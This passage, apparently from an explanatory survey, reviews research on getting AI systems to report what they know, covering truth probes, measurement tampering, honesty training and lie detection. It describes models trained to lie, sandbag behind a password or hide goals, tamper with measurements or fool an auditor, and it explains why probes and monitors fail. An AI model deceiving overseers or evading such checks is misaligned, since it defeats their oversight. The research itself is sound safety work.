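| CCS | None | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | All training questions | 83.7% |

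CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's own answers and the labelled probe. It did better when the researchers tried to mislead a model by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS still found the right answer in its activations 83.8 percent of the time. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so those models provided little test of CCS.

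Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that many things besides truth have the structure that CCS looks for. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as ending with the word "Banana", a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and be as far from 0.5 as possible, so the loss would be exactly zero.

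This proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could represent the property. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra words, its accuracy dropped to 50 percent, which is chance, and in many runs it perfectly identified which word had been added.

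In a more realistic version, each prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A reporter built on this probe would behave much like a human simulator, because it would state what a person thinks. For one model with further training to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

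### Carrying a probe from easy questions to hard ones

A developer who can label easy questions could train a probe on them and hope that it still works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They made 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 25 = 47.

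The researchers trained each probe on up to 4,000 labelled examples. In the most demanding test, they trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, and it had to identify the correct answers to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the model's answers were wrong by design. The best method used labels together with the same yes-and-no pairs as CCS, and reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89 percent when the training questions were not limited to easy ones.

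CCS recovered 54 percent when it learned from Alice's easy questions. Its score fell to 15 percent when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's, even though this gave it more unlabelled data. Mallen and colleagues concluded that CCS gains nothing directly from working without labels. Its advantage was that it rarely learned to follow Bob.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer no matter who was in the prompt, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well as on the best layer. A developer can apply this rule without any labels for Bob.

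They also built an alarm that needs no examples of wrong answers. It records the outputs of probes on all the layers for Alice's easy questions, then flags any question whose outputs don't fit the usual pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, but it can't supply the right answer.

These models learned to make errors through a short extra round of training that usually changed few of their weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76 to 69 percent. A model that had spent its whole training learning to say what people expect might be harder to probe.

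### A vault written in Python

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research recreated the diamond vault as a set of short computer programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" then act on it. Three measurements check whether the contents are shiny enough, hard enough and labelled "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for a rock of equal hardness, and the protector has changed the code so that the other two checks always succeed, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

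The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, about 10 percent of which had three positive measurements and no diamond. Roger and colleagues trained a small code model to predict the measurements. They then looked for a way to tell real diamonds from fakes without any labels identifying fakes.

One of their methods used programs in which the measurements disagreed. If a vault is hard enough but not shiny enough, a thief has probably taken the diamond and failed to fake every measurement. A probe trained to recognise those cases might also recognise successful tampering. Another method removed from the activations any simple trace of whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted programs. Without that shortcut, the probe might have to rely on whether the diamond was there.

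Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. Results were worse on three other datasets. One consisted of stories about an AI system that must reach a profit target and sometimes fools its auditor. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect on these stories, but the best method without those answers did far worse. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether code that passed its tests was correct, no method did much better than the baselines.

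Disagreeing measurements are easy to collect as a clue, but they appear only if tampering sometimes fails. A vault system that tampers only when it is certain to succeed would produce no such examples to train on.

### What later tests of probes found

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods under three less favourable conditions that the researchers expected in real tasks. It compared CCS, related probes, prompting, and a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

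The first test added something more conspicuous than truth. Most methods meant to identify accurate political statements sorted them by political leaning instead. The second used lopsided training data, such as a developer looking for malicious code would have, because almost all available code is harmless. The third mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer and should get middling scores. No method was reliable in any of the three tests. Combining several probes, or combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly.

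More varied training data can solve some of these problems. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained in the usual way had seemed to work less well on larger models. When the training data covered more styles of writing, probes for both the 4-billion and 27-billion models scored about 0.98 on styles that were not in that data.

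Other kinds of variety seem harder to cover. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well among five kinds of truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The same probes transferred much better in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. That training seems to move sycophancy into a separate part of the model's activity, so developers may need separate data to detect it.

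*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains one way that truth probes fail. In its experiments, a model holds a secret value, either 0 or 1, and must tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. Researchers first trained the probes only on conversations with allies, where the true value is always the one the model is supposed to say, so the training data didn't distinguish the two. In conversations with rivals, the probes scored near zero at the model's final layer because they followed the answer the model was supposed to give.

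When the researchers trained new probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, and varied how the model had to express its answers, the probes could still recover the true value, scoring 1.000 even for a model that lied to rivals every time. The researchers claim only that a probe can recover the value, not that the model believes or uses it.

The ally-only probes were ambiguous in the same way as a reporter that could be either a direct translator or a human simulator. Resolving the ambiguity required examples in which the model lied about something the researchers knew. Researchers can easily produce such examples when they choose the secret themselves, but finding them is much harder in the vault's case.

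### Training dishonest models to own up

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic imagined a truth serum for AI, a technique that turns any model into one that says what it believes. They compared candidates in five settings where a model lies:

| Setting | Model | How it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gives wrong multiple-choice answers when the user seems to want to cause harm |
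| MASK | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Makes false statements to suit an assigned role |
| Password lock | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, retrained | Does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, retrained | Obeys an encrypted instruction, then denies knowing about it |
| Hidden goal | Claude 3.5 Haiku, retrained | Denies the goal it learned in training |

They trained without labels from these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can supply such labels. For training data, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate about 10,000 sets of instructions that encouraged deception, such as telling a car-repair assistant to play down dangerous faults. In half of the data, a user asks the assistant whether it has deceptive instructions, and it admits that it does. In the other half, the assistant has just deceived the user, for example by telling a driver that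 a grinding brake is normal. The user asks whether that was honest, and the assistant says it wasn't.

Claude also wrote the honest replies, after the researchers added an instruction to be truthful. Nobody had to label ten thousand answers by hand.

The average honesty rate across the five settings rose from 27 percent to 52 percent after this training. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the rate to 65 percent. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary code, instructions and web text to check whether any extra training would make them forget how to lie. Those controls had a clearly smaller effect.

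The averages combine very different results. With training and prompting combined, the honesty rate was close to 80 percent or higher for harm pressure, MASK and the secret instruction. On the password-locked maths problems, the model recovered 58 percent of its unlocked performance. The rate was lowest for the hidden goal, at 36 percent with training alone and 10 percent with prompting alone. The starting average of 27 percent is a poor guide to honesty in ordinary use, because the researchers built the harm-pressure test entirely from questions that Claude had answered wrongly under pressure.

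Asking a model directly was hard to beat as a way to detect its lies. When Wang and colleagues showed a model its own statements and asked whether they contained anything false, its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking worked even for the three models they had trained to lie. With honesty training and a suitable prompt, the average AUROC rose to 0.88.

Truth probes did worse. An earlier study trained probes on honest and dishonest instructions to Llama 3.3 70B, and they scored 0.964 on a separate set of role-playing lies. The same method scored 0.696 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and adjustments raised this only to 0.816. Wang and colleagues then dropped the method, though they still consider probes useful for other purposes and suspect that honesty is especially hard to probe.

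Anthropic researchers also tried to create a separate honest persona that would know everything the assistant knew but not share its habit of lying. The honest persona still sometimes lied, and training it worked no better than training the assistant itself to be honest. *Split Personality Training* is based on a similar hope that a persona inside the model can draw on the model's knowledge more directly than an outside decoder could.

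Instead of training a model to be honest, an investigator can give it an honesty prompt and ask the same question several times. In four of the five settings, at least one of four such answers was honest more often than a single answer from a model with honesty training. Four answers take four times the computation of one. Somebody still has to work out which of the four is honest, which is feasible if one of them admits to something that an investigator can check.

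### Whether trained lies resemble natural ones

Wang and colleagues admit that their password-locked model may not be lying, since it might believe its wrong answers or believe different things in different contexts. When they had it continue the conversation in the user's role, the simulated user rejected 77 percent of the wrong solutions but also 40 percent of the correct ones.

Models that lie because of brief training may also be unusually easy to expose. The retrained models had learned to give false answers but not to defend them when questioned in another context. Wang and colleagues suggest that consistent deception may not easily arise by default, but they made little effort to produce models that lied consistently.

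*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by studying models whose developers had already censored them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on several datasets meant to encourage honesty, including follow-up questions about whether an earlier answer was honest. Fine-tuning on a control dataset, Alpaca, which contains ordinary requests and responses, also produced high honesty scores. The researchers suggest that ordinary chat training may encourage honesty. If so, special honesty data may matter less for some natural lies than it did in Anthropic's tests, where ordinary data helped much less.

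### Telling a model who is judging it

Anthropic's tests used only honest training data. Harris and colleagues designed Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which describes the evaluator to the model, for developers who can describe the flaws in their feedback.

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing that was always biased. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts and produced responses from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version of the model was trained with a correct description of each response's viewpoint, a second with shuffled descriptions, and a third with none. At test time, the researchers asked for "unbiased" responses, a description that had never appeared in training.

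The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the suggestible evaluator of one-digit sums. The table adds each original model, without any of this training.

| Measure | No descriptions | Shuffled descriptions | Correct descriptions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy in judging the user's sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

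The shuffled descriptions did not improve results, so the gains did not come merely from a longer prompt. On politics, however, the original model was the most even-handed. Training on biased text reduced even-handedness, and correct descriptions prevented a little under half of that loss. The original model also refused more requests, though its refusal score was still low. Harris and colleagues treat these results as only indicative because the responses were graded by another AI model, from the same family as the model that wrote the training text.

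The sums are closer to the problem of honest reporting. Qwen can presumably add one-digit numbers, yet it judged barely half of the users' answers correctly and often agreed with wrong ones. With correct descriptions, its average accuracy rose by more than 20 points, although accuracy varied widely between the nine training runs.

The reward helps explain why descriptions mattered. On a wrong sum, the truth earned 1 point and flattery earned 0.5 to 1.5, depending on the evaluator. If those levels were evenly spread, both answers earned 1 point on average, so a model with no description could agree with every user without lowering its average reward. A model that identified the level could average 1.125 points on wrong sums by telling the truth when flattery earned less than 1 and flattering when it earned more, but only if it could distinguish wrong sums from correct ones.

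The same arithmetic suggests a limit, because about half of the evaluators in training already rewarded the truth more than flattery. The model only had to continue a pattern it had seen. The equivalent in the vault would be having some overseers who reward the truth about tampering. If no overseer can recognise a certain trick, they all reward the same wrong answer, and the model has no such pattern to continue.

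### Losses in performance

Most of these methods need little data, and a probe needs very little computation. A probe adds about one weight for each activation in a single layer, and CCS runs the model twice for each question, whereas an activation oracle is a second model as large as the first. Probes also don't change the model, so they can't lower its performance as fine-tuning can. Wang and colleagues note that if an honest version of a model weren't capable enough to sell, a developer could still use it in-house to check the commercial version.

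Two results suggest that the loss can be small. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B using the scores of probes, which they kept updating as the model changed. They adjusted the model only where a probe's score was not yet within a safe margin. From the saved versions that kept at least 95 percent of the original's performance on tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions, they chose the one with the highest MASK score, and it was more honest than the original. Because the researchers set the 95 percent limit themselves, this shows that some gain in honesty was possible with at most a 5 percent loss in performance, but not how much performance a fully honest model would lose. The chosen version was also no more inclined than the original to refuse harmless requests.

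*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the second result, from a 2025 study by Irpan and colleagues. They trained Gemma-2-2B to respond to loaded prompts as it already responded to neutral ones. Its score for avoiding sycophancy rose from 48.9 to about 62, and its general knowledge hardly changed. Training on outdated responses that the model had not written itself damaged its abilities. A model's own honest answers may therefore be the best training material as well as the easiest to obtain, if it answers honestly under some conditions.

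*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also reports that if only 1 to 5 percent of otherwise clean training examples are bad, a model can become substantially less honest, even on subjects unrelated to those examples. Training a model on conversations that biased users preferred had a similar effect, without any deliberately false data. Developers who use 10,000 examples to train a model to be honest may have to put much more work into checking the rest of their data.

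### Answer keys and familiar concepts

The researchers could always check the correct answers, and some used them to make choices that an overseer without them could not. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to decide which of the two groups CCS found was the true one, though they describe a way to do without them. Roger and colleagues used correct answers to decide which methods to feature in their paper. The researchers who trained Qwen3-14B picked the version that scored highest on MASK. Wang and colleagues trained without labels from their settings, but they needed those labels to find that fine-tuning worked better than probes. An overseer without correct answers would have to choose a method based on its results elsewhere.

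The questions were also about things that people have words for, such as whether a film review is positive, a sum is right or a Python list contains a diamond. The language models had learned from human writing, where those concepts are common. This probably helps a simple probe, since a model trained on thousands of film reviews is likely to represent their sentiment. The vault's owner also asks about a familiar object, but his predictor may track it as an arrangement of atoms or in terms that people have never used.

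## How translation costs grow when AI and human concepts differ

If the vault's predictor has no variable that simply means "diamond", a reporter has to translate the predictor's beliefs to answer a question about a diamond. An *ontology* is the set of concepts or variables a mind or model uses to represent the world, and an *ontology mismatch* is a difference between a system's ontology and the human one. The fifth premise of the argument that honesty takes almost no extra work is that this translation still takes little work as systems improve.

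Translation takes work at two stages. A person or training process first has to find out which of the system's variables correspond to which human concepts, and the reporter then has to apply that mapping to each question. Similarly, an interpreter may spend years learning Hungarian and then need only seconds for each sentence. If finding the mapping takes a million hours of computation and applying it takes one, the first answer takes a million and one hours, but the average over a million questions is two. If applying the mapping takes a thousand hours, every answer takes at least that much computation, however easy the mapping was to find.

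### Three kinds of mismatch

The system may use a finer model than people do. A person thinks of a one-carat diamond as a single solid object, while a predictor that models atoms would have to track about 10²² of them. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that models vibrating strings where physicists describe particles. They like such examples because they are simple, but they don't expect them to be common. They think such a case might be among the easier ones if it did arise, because scientists could work out how the new structures make up the old ones.

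A second possibility is that the AI's model uses abstractions people lack and skips the level of detail they care about. An AI might forecast the next few decades from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Suppose it predicts that 3 percent of a town's residents will leave next year, and a resident asks whether their neighbour plans to go. The system would have to work that out separately, if its model contains enough information to do so. Christiano and colleagues expect such a system to be good at predicting what individuals will *say*, which makes it easy for training to produce a human simulator.

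They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the system's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than human ones and may not look like concepts at all. A system might mix its beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. In the language models of 2021, they saw some structures they could recognise and many they couldn't. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find, or that some of the models' thinking might be alien and have no short explanation.

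In a messy case, the description of how human concepts relate to the system's internal state might be longer than that of the system itself. Honest reporting would then add more length than the whole predictor did, and the fifth premise would be false. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know how likely this is, and are unsure whether ontology mismatch makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty of getting a system to report what it knows.

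### Looking for a glider

The Game of Life offers a simple example of what a translator has to do. Suppose the predictor tracks individual cells, but people see only counts for blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and somebody asks whether a certain block contains a glider.

A glider consists of five live cells in a three-by-three square. It goes through four shapes and then repeats, one cell further along a diagonal. Four shapes and four directions of travel make 16 patterns. The translator should also check that the cells around the square are dead, to exclude five cells that belong to something larger, so it has to look at 25 cells for each pattern. The block has about a million places where the pattern could be, so a crude search takes up to 1,000,000 × 16 × 25 = 400 million comparisons. A better program would rule out most places after checking one or two cells.

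This assumes that the translator knows the state of every cell. But the predictor has to infer the board from counts, so it spreads its probability over many possible boards. There are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to place five live cells in a block, and only about 16 million of them are gliders. Scattered cells die at the next step, so later counts rule out most of the other boards, but some uncertainty usually remains. Christiano and colleagues have the translator add up the probability of every history in which the right pattern appears at the right place and time. If there are too many histories to list, the translator could sample them. With 100 sampled boards and a true probability of 70 percent, its answer would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the search would take 100 times as long as for a single board.

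Overlapping patterns cause another difficulty. A large mass of changing cells may produce the five cells of a glider, with dead cells around them, and destroy them one step later. The search reports a glider, but people in this world think of a glider as something that travels, so they might well say there wasn't one. The translator could follow the cells for four more steps to see whether the same shape reappears one cell along, or it could require 40 steps. People's past answers don't show which test is right, because nobody in this world has ever seen a cell.

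Following each candidate for longer adds computation to every answer, while choosing the rule is part of finding the mapping. Once the rule is chosen, the translator's work may still be small compared with the predictor's. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a set of notes from a week's work with Christiano that the 2021 report superseded, describes a much larger world. People see a million counts at a time, each covering 10 million by 10 million cells, and get a new picture every 100 million steps. A predictor that updated every cell in view at every step would make 10²⁸ updates between pictures. A crude search of the whole view for gliders takes at most 4 × 10²² comparisons, or four millionths of that number.

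By this measure, applying the mapping adds almost nothing to what the predictor already does. A human simulator may still use less computation than applying the mapping, because it only reasons about a million counts, so a penalty on computation could favour the simulator even here.

### A shortcut through the camera

The notes on the Game of Life address a hard case Christiano posed, in which the easiest way to translate is to generate observations and ask what a person would infer from them. If people label old videos of rooms after finding out whether each one had a cat in it, their answers are better than anyone could give from the video alone. To match them, a system may have to simulate the room in detail, which seems to rule out a system that merely copies a viewer's guesses.

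The system still has to connect its simulation to the word "cat". It could learn which parts of the simulation make up a cat. Or it could work like the human simulator, by filming the simulated room with a simulated camera and stating what a viewer would conclude. The second method takes very little extra description, because the system already needs models of the room and of how people think about rooms, but it would give wrong answers if the camera in the simulation were hacked.

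The same thing can happen in the Game of Life. People in that world distinguish unchanging "still life" from constantly changing "soup". Suppose they build thick walls of still life to protect something valuable, and an adversary turns part of a wall into soup that regulates itself to keep the number of live cells in each block constant. A reporter that relies on these counts outputs that the wall is intact, even though the predictor represents cells that are constantly changing.

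For this question, the direct mapping is short too. A region is a still life if none of its cells change, which a predictor that tracks cells can check easily. But the direct mapping can get longer as the vocabulary grows, because each new kind of object may need its own definition in terms of cells. The route through the counts works for all of them because it uses the definitions people already have.

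### Concepts that a good model cannot avoid

Some concepts may be so useful that any good model contains them in some form, in which case a translator would always have something to find. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result of this kind. The result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. For questions about honesty, Alice can be the overseer and Bob the AI system.

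The theorem assumes that the agents give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂. It also assumes that each agent has an unobserved variable, Λ, that fully explains how the two parts are connected:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. Alice's variable satisfies a further condition, *redundancy*, if anyone could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. They prove in Theorem 2 that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

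Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Once the gas in a sealed container has reached equilibrium, either of two well-separated portions is enough to measure its temperature. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one portion reveals almost nothing about the other. If Bob has never heard of temperature but his model explains everything the two portions have in common, then his variables must determine the temperature.

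This is because information about the temperature appears in both portions, and everything they share has to pass through Bob's variable. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since that would also explain the connection between the portions. If Alice's variable has to be a function of anything Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The second batch leaves her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Most of the uncertainty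 comes from coins very close to fair. If Alice thinks only of "heads coins" and "tails coins" and Bob tracks exact biases, a reporter can translate for her almost perfectly, except when a coin is very close to fair.

This supports the fifth premise for facts that leave traces in many places, as the position of a diamond usually does, but not for every fact an overseer might ask about. If a thief tapes a photograph over the camera lens, the footage looks the same wherever the diamond is, so it can't serve as one of the theorem's two parts. The theorem would apply only if two other parts of the world, such as the pedestal and the thief's bag, each revealed the theft and the overseer and the predictor agreed on the probabilities for both. Wentworth and Lorell note that some pairs of observables have no natural latent.

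The theorem shows that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, but that function might be very long or slow to compute. The agents would also still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as hard work.

### Whether large models come to share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think minds largely converge on similar concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. They also cite the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper. It holds that as neural networks grow, their representations approach a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If human concepts belong to that shared model, translation should get easier as systems improve.

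Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. More capable language models shared more matches with the image model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures to choose from. The two models shared 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pictures, where chance would give about 1 percent, but only 0.8 percent with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pair one car with another because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image model's nearest match is a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.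 Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept sharing neighbours as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Broad categories might be enough to ask whether there is a diamond on the pedestal, but they would be less useful for asking whether it is the same diamond as yesterday.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) adds another criticism, showing that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to estimate how much of each score was due to chance. When they corrected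 for this, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which items are close to each other, though not on how close. Koepke and colleagues suspect that this remaining agreement is the same coarse overlap they found.

Some of the similarity between language models may come from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a score that equals 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made them less alike. The trained models agreed most in the early stages, which process input, and on hard problems that they got wrong. They agreed less on conclusions, which are usually what an overseer wants to know.

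*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the rival hypotheses conflict because they use different criteria for when two representations match. For a translator, the useful criterion is whether a mapping found on known examples also works on new ones. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with the Jacobian lens, which gives each word a direction in a model's activations. They looked for a rotation that would line up one model's directions with another's.

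One test used a rotation to carry a concept from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. The researchers fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, about 11 percent of the available vocabulary, which did not include "elephant" or "dog". They then took the difference between those two words in Llama, rotated it, and added it to Qwen's internal representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen answered that the picture showed an elephant. A similar rotation worked on image classifiers trained without any text. Between language models, a rotation was 92 percent as effective at steering the output as the best linear map.

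This suggests, encouragingly, that finding a mapping may not be difficult. A single rotation worked for words that nobody had matched by hand, and a map between these two models has only about four million entries (4,096 by 1,024), compared with Llama's eight billion parameters. Applying it takes one multiplication per entry. Models from different families became more alike as they grew to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so beyond that size, larger models were no harder or easier to match.

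However, all of these concepts were English words or the names of image categories, so the tests could not show whether the models also have concepts without names, or whether a rotation would map those from one model to another. Agreement between two networks also doesn't establish that either of them agrees with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under the hypothesis, if human brains share the same picture of reality, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models trained on several kinds of data should all match recordings of brain activity more closely. Even with a close match, a reporter would still have to find out what each pattern means.

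### Teaching people a machine's concepts

People may be able to learn a concept that a system represents even if they have no word for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing only against itself. The researchers searched its internal representations for new concepts. They kept a concept only if it was absent from human games and they could teach it to another AI system, which showed that it carried useful information.

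Four of the world's top grandmasters then had a fixed amount of time to study example positions for each concept, along with parts of AlphaZero's search that explained them by showing lines of play the concept had motivated. All four did better than they had at the start. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, since the players were compared with their own earlier performance.

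The result suggests that people can learn some machine concepts with effort. The researchers had to extract the concepts, test them on another AI system and find examples, and the students were among the best players alive. The selection also favoured concepts that could be taught, because the researchers discarded any that the other system failed to learn. This would probably have excluded messy structures of the kind Christiano and colleagues fear.

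Most of this work goes into finding the mapping, and people have to repeat the teaching for each new student and concept. An overseer can avoid much of the work by asking only about familiar things. The owner of the vault doesn't need to learn a new concept to understand that his diamond is gone, though he might need several to understand how the thief took it.

### When several mappings fit

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that translation may have no single right answer. In his best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "a moment in a rabbit's life", and all three fit what the linguist has heard. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same worry to models of the world, because two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures.

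Like the linguist, a reporter trained on human answers has evidence that fits many different mappings. Suppose a predictor has only ten yes-or-no variables, and so 1,024 possible states, and people have correctly labelled 1,000 of them "safe" or "not safe". Each of the other 24 could have either label, so almost 17 million mappings fit everything people have said. Most are arbitrary and take a long description, so training that favours short descriptions is unlikely to produce them. But the correct mapping may also take a long description, and then the same training is unlikely to produce it either.

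Asking more questions helps expose a bad translation, because concepts are connected. A translation that confuses diamonds with glass replicas will fail when somebody asks which would scratch a window. But Christiano and colleagues warn that when human concepts are very complicated functions of the predictor's internal state, a reporter can in effect make up the structure people are looking for. It would then give consistent answers about a diamond that corresponds to nothing in the predictor. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of what the translating functions should do, or even an argument that such functions must exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human ones both correspond to reality, and that a translator should combine the two correspondences.

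One way to narrow the choice is to require that translation fit with prediction. Let *s*′ be a state of the board in the Game of Life, C the translation into human concepts, P′ the true rules and P the rules that people believe. Translating a state and then predicting with the human rules should give the same result as predicting with the true rules and then translating:

P(C(*s*′)) = C(P′(*s*′)).

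*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* points out that a useless mapping passes this test. If C translates every board as an empty grid, both sides are always empty, because people expect an empty grid to stay empty. More generally, the test favours translations into whatever people can predict best. People predict gliders better than soup, so a mapping can score well by describing the world in terms of gliders, whether or not the board contains any.

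The correct mapping may fail the test. A *glider gun* is a pattern that keeps producing gliders. People in this world don't know about glider guns and would mistake one for ordinary soup, which they believe occasionally produces a glider by chance. An honest reporter that has found a gun would tell them that a billion gliders are about to come out of the soup. Under their own model, the probability of this is practically zero, so a training method that penalised improbable answers would penalise this correct one.

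All these cases have a right answer, which people would accept if they knew what the predictor knows. The extra work goes into finding the mapping that gives that answer. Other questions may stay open however much anyone knows. Christiano and colleagues mention a thief who replaces the atoms of a diamond one by one over many years. A system could know the history of every atom and still be unable to say whether the original diamond is in the vault, because the human idea of "the same diamond" was never that precise. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and concentrate on clear ones, such as a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake. An overseer can often avoid unclear cases too, by rejecting any plan whose outcome the system can't describe as clearly safe.

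### Questions that don't carry over

A question can also depend on something that the other ontology doesn't contain, and that even a complete record would not supply. In the 2021 version of the Game of Life, people believe that a patch of soup gives off a glider in 2 percent of steps. They think of this as a property of soup, the way people think of a die as having a one-in-six chance of landing on six. But the true rules are deterministic, so the predictor can compute from the full set of cells whether this patch will give off a glider at the next step.

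If somebody asks how likely the patch is to give off a glider, the reporter could give the predictor's own probability, which might be 99 percent. It could also give the rate for patches of this size in general, which might be 2 percent. The first figure is better for predicting what happens next, and the second is closer to what the person thinks they are asking about. The reporter can state both and explain the difference in a sentence or two. But the predictor may never have needed the average over other patches, so the second figure could require an extra calculation just to answer the question.

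The glider gun presents the opposite problem, because the predictor represents something people have no word for. "This soup is about to release a billion gliders" is true and uses only concepts people already have, so they can act on it, for example by moving whatever is in the way. But if they ask why it will happen, the reporter can't explain until someone teaches them what a glider gun is.

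## Reports of a system's own goals and plans

When an overseer asks a system about its goals and plans, the answer may need less translation than one about atoms or gliders, because the terms are familiar, but it can be harder to get. The sixth premise of the argument that honesty takes a capable system almost no extra work is that reporting does not set back anything the system is pursuing. That premise is false for the navigation system trained to bring in tunnel tolls, which would lose one toll by admitting that the free bridge had reopened and could lose many more by admitting that it steers drivers towards the tunnel.

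### Acting on a goal without describing it

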